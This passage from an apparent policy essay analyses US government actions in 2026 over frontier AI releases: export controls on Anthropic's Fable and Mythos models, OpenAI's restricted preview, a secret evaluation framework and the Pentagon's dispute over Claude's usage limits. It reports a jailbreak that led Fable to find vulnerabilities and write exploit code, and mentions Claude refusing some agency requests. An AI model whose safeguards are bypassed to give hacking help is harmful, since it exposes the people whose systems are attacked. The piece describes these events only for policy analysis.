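Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written before the export controls, points out that the 30 days run before a model's release to the trusted partners. News reports often described the period as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long early access lasts or require a public release afterwards. The government and a developer could therefore restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

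The clause disclaiming any licensing requirement means only that this section of the order does not authorise one. Another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, so the Commerce Department kept its export powers. A third clause gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue if officials ignored the disclaimer.

On paper, the review resembled the American drug law of 1938, which gave the FDA 60 days to object before a drug could go on sale. But the review was weaker, because developers did not have to take part and the order gave officials no power to object.

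### Fable and Mythos go offline

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. At 5.21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

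The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

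Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is a strong argument against recalling Fable over that one report, though it comes from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic also acknowledged that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Officials who had just learned of a narrow jailbreak could reasonably wonder what else would get through the safeguards. Anthropic responded that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow ones would halt nearly all new releases.

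Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff to work alongside government evaluators and computing power for the government's testing and research.

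Before the directive, officials could ask for stronger safeguards and Anthropic could decline. The directive changed the default to no release, as a power of recall does in the bargaining example, and Anthropic accepted a stricter classifier that it knew would frustrate users. It is harder to judge how much safety improved. If other models could do everything in the Amazon report, the new classifier stopped Fable from doing something that competing products still allowed.

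### How an export rule stopped a product at home

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls, which govern what American companies send abroad. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia, the chipmaker, received such letters in 2025 about exports to China, but that no one had previously used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

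The regulations also cover some transfers inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Commerce required a licence for both kinds of transfer, so Anthropic could no longer serve a customer in Paris or a French tourist in Boston. Americans kept the legal right to use the models but lost access because the company couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

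That side effect may not recur. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' citizenship and nationality. A company that can check nationality could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. The government would then be deciding who can use the model rather than removing it from the market.

The legal basis for the directive is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the department restricted foreigners from every country and did not explain which military uses it feared. It also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

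Even if that law covers the models, using one may not count as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, but someone who sends Fable a question sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it said potential access to technology is not a release.

Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, it argues, a chatbot's answer should not count as a release just because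 distillation is possible. Commerce would then have had no authority over foreigners inside the United States.

Commerce might have avoided this problem by listing frontier models as controlled items. But in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

Anthropic did not ask a court to decide any of this. After losing access, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. HSF Kramer suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may get faster and better results by cooperating than by going to court. That is sensible advice for a company losing sales every day, but if developers follow it, courts will have few chances to define the limits of the power, so a veto can work even when its legal basis is weak.

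A licence requirement also makes a developer wait for permission to release its model, whereas the voluntary review in the June order lets it release the model once the 30 days are over. Drug companies have had to wait for permission since 1962, but they have the FDA's published procedures to follow, and AI developers have no equivalent. Anthropic could tell its customers only that it was working to restore access as soon as possible. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would have made them safe enough. It adds that Anthropic had to negotiate in private because it had no established way to appeal.

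### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the company would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, The Information reported. The request came from the White House's cybersecurity office and its science policy office. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

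The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that Sol, the strongest of the three models in its series, had not crossed the company's "Cyber Critical" threshold. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete, working attack on its own. OpenAI admitted that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and cited this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. It also objected to making such a process the long-term default, which it said keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

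OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, but Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch, so the request changed what it released. The request came two weeks after Anthropic had lost its newest products in one evening. The Center for American Progress regards the export controls as an implicit threat to every later developer. A veto can influence a proposal in this way without anyone using it, though OpenAI's own doubts about the model may have made it easier for the company to agree.

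According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The approval came five weeks after the government had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August they went over the result with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but did not publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

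Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, companies' models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Various officials would take part, with no single agency in charge. It was still unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government could.

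The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. That is an odd gap in a security review, because no one can recall these models once people have downloaded them. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

The White House argues that national security tests may contain classified information. A spokesperson added that it would not necessarily share unclassified material with everyone either, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing exact test questions could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. But those risks do not explain why officials cannot say who may apply for early access, how long a review can last or how a company can contest a decision.

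The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, used to publish some of its model reviews, which gave the public another source of information. Officials told CAISI to pause those reports while they put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

Secrecy also favors the companies that officials invite. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that firms outside the briefings will not opt in because they know too little about the terms. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), and a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the document. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to ask for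 the evaluation criteria and the grounds for restricting Anthropic, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. The commitment is "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It resembles a safety duty in content but lacks the legal force of one, and it does not settle who can refuse a release.

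The AI testing framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

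### What officials blocked and what they directed

The government stopped some things in these months and chose others, often in a single decision.

| Step | What officials stopped | What officials chose |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Nothing | A say in who gets early access to covered models |
| Export controls, 12 June | Use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, which in practice ended all use | Nothing beyond the nationality rule |
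| Approval of Mythos 5, 26 June | Use by everyone not yet approved | The US organisations that could have the model back |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | General release until July | Which of OpenAI's customers came first |
| Framework, August | Nothing, according to its voluntary terms | Trusted partners, on unpublished criteria |

None of these steps required a company to build a new model. The new classifier did change Fable, but Anthropic designed it to address the reported hazard.

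Accounts differ on how much say officials had over who could use GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback. Officials who can only remove names from a company's list have less power than officials who can add names, because they cannot make the company serve anyone it did not propose. But if no customer has access at first, officials who reject most of the names are in effect choosing who gets it.

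Choosing partners for early access can improve safety, because defenders can fix their weaknesses before criminals have the same tool. This works only if the partners are the organisations with the most to defend, or those that supply their software. The June order suggests such a choice by mentioning critical infrastructure, but nobody outside the process can check whether officials have followed it.

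### Was the intervention justified?

The administration's security case rests on the damage these models could do to computer systems. HSF Kramer cites press reports that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems and that American banks were rushing to repair flaws it had exposed. Roytburg and Nolan say the aim was to keep such abilities away from criminals and hostile states. Fable was already available to hundreds of millions of people on 12 June. If the jailbreak had proved broad, attackers could have used it while officials were investigating, whereas the government could reverse a mistaken suspension.

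This is a good argument for a power to suspend a model quickly. It is a weaker defence of what followed, because the case for acting before the evidence is complete no longer holds once experts have had time to examine that evidence. It also does not explain why the government gave Anthropic so little information, since a developer that knows what is wrong can fix it sooner.

Some of the administration's critics accept part of the security case. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks the order's benchmark for dangerous abilities is a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order. Anthropic said on the day it lost Fable that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory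 process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that the directive met none of those conditions.

Cato opposes an FDA for AI but considers the present arrangement worse than a formal one. A licensing agency set up by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and hear appeals. The Plan B case partly supports this comparison. The FDA's formal procedures did not prevent a political refusal, but the missing signatures showed auditors that something was wrong. When a process is informal, auditors have no normal practice to compare a decision with.

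Just Security presents cooperation between the government and developers as a greater concern than conflict. It argues that the leading firms can use a partnership with the White House to jointly control advanced AI and keep out competitors. The events of June fit this account poorly, since Anthropic lost its newest products and both companies objected in public. The August meetings fit it better, because large companies learned the terms of a review that many smaller ones could not read.

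The Center for American Progress focuses on favouritism and gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee, or they could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The published rules would not prevent either.

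### Is there evidence of actual abuse?

Suspicion about the government's motives centres on the directive to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the model did not seriously frighten officials and that they were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. The 90-minute deadline, the poorly matched legal citation and the thin evidence are consistent with that view, but also with officials being alarmed, in a hurry and working with a law that Congress did not write for AI.

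Several facts count against the view that the directive was purely retaliation. It followed a technical report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner, and even Anthropic accepts that the report prompted it. The controls ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had blocked the reported technique. OpenAI also faced restrictions, which Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats as settling whether the government was singling Anthropic out. They settle it only partly, because the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch but sent Anthropic an order after its own. That difference could reflect hostility, or simply that Fable was already on the market.

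Cato goes further and says the episode shows that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The record does not support this, since Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government before the launch. The episode shows instead that taking part in testing did not protect a developer.

The Center for American Progress, Cato and Just Security cite no case in which officials demanded money, a political favour or a change in a model's opinions in return for letting it go on sale. There is strong evidence that officials had an opportunity to abuse their power, and some circumstantial evidence of a bad motive in the Anthropic case, but no proof of a corrupt bargain.

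Secrecy makes that less reassuring. If officials removed a company from OpenAI's list because of its politics, the company might never learn that it had been on the list. TechRadar reports that in September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies for the framework's unclassified records, including the identities of participants and the rules on access. Those records could show whether officials have favoured anyone.

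## What happens when a government tries to direct AI development?

In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic supply its models for every lawful military purpose, including two uses the company had ruled out. Officials threatened to compel the company under a wartime production law, then dropped that threat and excluded it from defence work. The government never got what it demanded, and two courts have since disagreed about whether it could punish Anthropic for refusing. Neither court had to decide whether a president can order an AI developer to change a model or its terms of sale.

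### What each side wanted

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides dispute little of it. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had looser terms than ordinary customers. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The federal appeals ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) gives an example of lethal autonomous warfare in which Claude identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches a weapon by itself.

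The Pentagon did not object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new deployment, it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all of the department's AI contracts.

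Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on technical grounds, because it did not think Claude could run them reliably enough given the possible consequences of a mistake. Its objection to surveillance was partly legal, because it thought AI enabled kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

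The two sides may have differed little in practice, and their dispute was mostly about who should set the limits. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But his assurance, unlike a contract, would not bind his successors.

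### The argument against a supplier's veto

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a company from sensitive defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

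The government's case is a serious one, because commanders need to know that their equipment will do what they ask, and voters can remove a president but not a technology executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the operational uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government.

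Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an incoming attack could not wait for that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department before the deadline that he did not object to it.

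A supplier has a veto over military policy only if nobody can replace it in time. Anthropic's veto was narrower, because it covered the Pentagon's use of Claude for surveillance but not its use of other companies' AI. The Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reports that Anthropic was the last of its peers to hold out against the department's terms for a new internal military network. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon almost as soon as Anthropic's talks broke down.

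Replacing a model takes time, though. The government allowed up to six months to remove Claude from its systems, and a refusal by Anthropic could have hurt it during those months. But Anthropic had few ways to enforce a refusal. According to evidence the government did not rebut, the company cannot see the military's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. It could complain of a breach of contract or decline to supply the next model. The threat of refusal was therefore serious for the military's future planning, but much less serious during a battle.

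A developer's veto has the same faults as any other veto. A company could refuse uses the public badly needs, perhaps to please its investors, and no election would correct it. But the veto also has the usual limits, since a developer that refuses to help with surveillance cannot order the Pentagon to do something else.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has renewed it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The original version also let the president requisition property and control prices and wages, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953.

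Two of the Defense Production Act's remaining powers matter here. The first, which Rozenshtein (2026) calls queue-jumping in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, lets the government issue a priority order that requires a company to serve it before other customers. An AI developer would have to give the government priority access to the same model everyone else gets. The second power goes much further, letting the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence, and require a company to accept a contract. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but the power remains largely untested. President Biden had already used a separate part of the act to make AI developers report on training and safety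 tests.

Whether the act would have worked against Anthropic depends on what the government demanded. Suppose it had asked for the same Claude model without the contract's limits. The government could argue that only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Federal regulations let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The law on allocation is much broader, and Rozenshtein thinks it arguably favours the government.

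If the government had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer resisted certain tasks, the retrained model would look more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the act lets them compel a company to make something it does not ordinarily sell. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to allow this. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of sweeping powers drawn from vague statutes, and recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. The government could point out that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

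Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order this because Congress had not granted that authority. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which explicitly gives it power to compel companies. But it would also face a free-speech objection. If training a model is a form of expression, an order to retrain it would force the company to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled that question. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though his analysis of the act contains some of the best arguments for the government.

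Accounts of the threat don't make clear what Hegseth was demanding. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he might force the company to "tailor its model to the military's needs", which suggests retraining. Anthropic's head of policy, who was in the room, described a demand for the company's services without the restrictions. The difference would have mattered because Claude's training could lead it to refuse a task even after the contract allowed it.

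A threat of this kind can work without a court's approval. A company that defies an order under the act risks criminal penalties, so it would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to intervene. The Cato Institute warned that other companies would notice what the government was willing to do to force changes in a product. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said the threat would destroy bipartisan support for the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). That support mattered because most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a House bill proposed to extend them for five years (Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

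### From compulsion to exclusion

Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, as the Center for American Progress pointed out at the time. To use the Defense Production Act, he would have had to treat Anthropic's technology as essential to national defence, but to declare a supply-chain risk he had to treat it as a danger. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the act by the deadline.

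On the afternoon of 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He announced the supply-chain designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

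These measures went well beyond switching suppliers, which would have left Anthropic free to keep its other customers. Hegseth's announcement would have made every military supplier choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Government lawyers later backed away from the wider boycott in court, and by April contractors could again do ordinary business with Anthropic (JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*).

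### Two courts, two answers

Each law defines a supply-chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to bring its challenges in separate courts. The law at issue before Judge Lin in California concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The best evidence was the government's four-page justification, in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" through the press. Lin also held that officials had denied Anthropic a fair hearing, that the company did not fit the legal definition and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers.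 By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. It relied instead on a loss of trust, while other parts of the government were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work.

Her ruling did not give Anthropic a right to military contracts. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, provided it did so lawfully.

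A week later Michael wrote that the company was still designated a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). The second designation was still in force because the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend it in April. The judges said they were weighing the financial harm to one company against having a court manage how the military obtains vital technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

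On 25 September the same court voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the act requires no hostile motive. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing things government users asked for. The D.C. Circuit also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

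Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion through deception, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, quotes her warning that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is able and willing to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the legislative record also supports a narrower reading than the one the majority drew from the dictionary.

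Both rulings could survive on that point because the two laws are worded differently. The disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Lin's account of motive is more persuasive, since the Pentagon had worked under the same limits for two years and its own memorandum cited press coverage as a reason for the change. The majority had some basis for its concern about reliability, but the best-documented example is weak. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Neomi Rao, another judge in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That would be a reason to distrust every supplier's model,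 including those the Pentagon bought instead.

For now, the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude on the defence work that the second designation covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse wrote on 20 November that the judges would probably agree to rehear it, since the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In August, the government was also expected to appeal Lin's decision (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

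### The order against "woke AI"

A government can also direct AI development through what it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two conditions for the large language models (the AI behind chatbots) that federal agencies purchase. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it is meant to exclude.

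In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the White House, instructed agencies to write both conditions into their contracts for language models. Agencies must also collect documents from suppliers, such as usage policies and summaries of how a model was built and tested. They had until March 2026 to update their procedures. Under the order, a supplier that breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and be charged for removing its model.

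This is directive power over the government's own purchases, because officials choose a property of the product. It is much milder than the threat to Anthropic, since a developer can decline the sale or make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Asking for documents also gives officials less room for favouritism than grading a model's political answers would.

The condition could still affect other users. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer may prefer to adjust one model for everybody rather than maintain two. "Neutral" is also a loose standard, and an official who dislikes an accurate answer could call it partisan. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) counts purchasing rules and export controls as parts of a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without published rules. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could go further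 and secretly demand particular content before allowing a release, though it cites no case of this.

### What direction can do that a veto cannot

The measures in this dispute leave a developer with very different amounts of freedom. The table assumes that courts would uphold each one.

| Measure | What the government gets | What the developer can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase on the government's terms | A model with the properties it asked for | The sale |
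| Exclusion from defence work | Nothing from that developer | Any change to its terms, if it accepts the lost business |
| Priority order | An existing model, ahead of other customers | Changes to the model |
| Allocation on new terms | An existing model, for uses the developer had barred | Changes to the model |
| Forced retraining | A model the developer does not make | Nothing |

The last two measures carry a danger that the export controls of June 2026 did not, because those controls could only take a model away. An order could, for example, require that a model be retrained to track the movements, messages and purchases of millions of people, then delivered to one agency. This would create a new ability that only the agency had. Independent researchers could not test the model, and the people it tracked might never learn of it.

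If the government can compel the developer, the order would also remove the safeguard of the developer's ability to refuse. Surveillance programmes have usually needed many analysts and engineers, any of whom could object, resign or tell a journalist. A capable model could do much of their work, leaving the developer as one of the few outsiders in a position to say no.

Limiting the order to lawful uses protects only against uses that the law prohibits. Amodei argued that AI could make a seemingly harmless legal surveillance power far more intrusive. An agency might lawfully hold many separate records about each person that no official had time to combine, but a model could combine them for everyone.

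But a developer's refusal is a fragile protection. Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic's future owners could do the same. A government able to train its own model would not need a developer's consent.

### The case for letting governments direct

Supporters of directive power can point to emergencies in which markets were too slow. The Korean War rationing applied to goods that factories already made, such as copper, and the government had to decide quickly who got them. AI could create a similar shortage. If a cyberattack hit the power grid and computing capacity were scarce, a priority order could put the grid's defenders ahead of companies that use the same model to write advertisements.

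Such an order would delay other customers for a while but would not change what the model can do. Most defensive needs are like this one. Allocation on new terms is harder to justify, except in cases like the earlier example of hospitals under attack. Forced retraining is the hardest of the three to justify, because a government can usually pay for a new tool instead, and the Pentagon had several willing companies.

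Anthropic's supporters sometimes underrate the argument from public accountability. Citizens have no say in a company's usage policy, which its managers can rewrite, and it would be strange if the rules for a country's weapons depended on which supplier won the contract. This supports public control over the limits, but it does not show that the defence secretary should set them alone. Hegseth was asking for the right to use the technology in any lawful way when Congress had not yet written rules for military AI. Rozenshtein thinks that if legislators had set limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military and Hegseth would never have made the threat.

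## How can a power to block turn into a power to direct?

An official who can only refuse a product can still influence what a company makes, whom it serves and what it says by offering approval in exchange for concessions. Some officials approve a model only if the developer changes it. Others let one company or customer go ahead while the rest wait. Officials can also use linkage, asking for something unrelated to the hazard, such as money or friendlier news coverage. The company can always decline and go without approval, but that may hurt it so much that it agrees to nearly everything the official would have ordered.

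### What a month of delay can buy

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a model and loses $500 million for each month that sales are delayed. An official can hold up approval for a month without giving a reason. The developer will accept any demand from the official that costs it less than $500 million to avoid the delay.

The purpose of the demand does not affect the developer's financial calculation. Suppose a better safeguard, a donation to a fund that the official controls, and a surveillance tool for a ministry would each cost $200 million. The developer would agree to any of them, so the official decides which one the developer provides. The corrupt minister in the earlier example could not obtain a system for identifying journalists' sources by refusing other models, but could obtain one by making it a condition of approval.

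The longer the official can delay, the more the developer will concede. If the official can hold the application for six months, the developer will make concessions worth up to $3 billion. If a court could overturn an unjustified delay within a week, that limit would fall to about $115 million. The developer would concede more if a rival had approval, because customers who switch during the wait may never come back.

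An official who demands unrelated favours along with safeguards gets less safety than one who demands only safeguards. Suppose a month's delay would cost the developer $500 million. If it has already agreed to $400 million in favours to avoid the delay, it will spend no more than $100 million on safeguards before it prefers to wait.

Delay can also hurt the official, for instance if voters are impatient for the model, and a developer that knows this may hold out. But the official seldom loses anything close to $500 million a month.

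### Conditions: what Chinese chatbots have to answer

China's registration system for generative AI began as something much weaker than a veto. In 2022 the government required companies to register their content recommendation algorithms within ten working days after launch. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that this looked like simple registration after the fact. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) used similar wording. Its article on services able to shape public opinion required them to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, but did not mention a licence.

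In practice, the national internet regulator added a second, much harder registration for chatbots and other public services. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers about it between April and June 2024. A company submits its own test results and gives officials accounts to try the model before launch. If the officials dislike the model's behaviour, the company trains it further and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some companies may be stuck in this loop for a long time.

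Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms only have to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan says that regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. Later evidence supports Sheehan's account, at least for public-facing services. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the regulator may take unfiled services offline and that app stores must check compliance before listing them. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on models already on file had completed a separate local registration.

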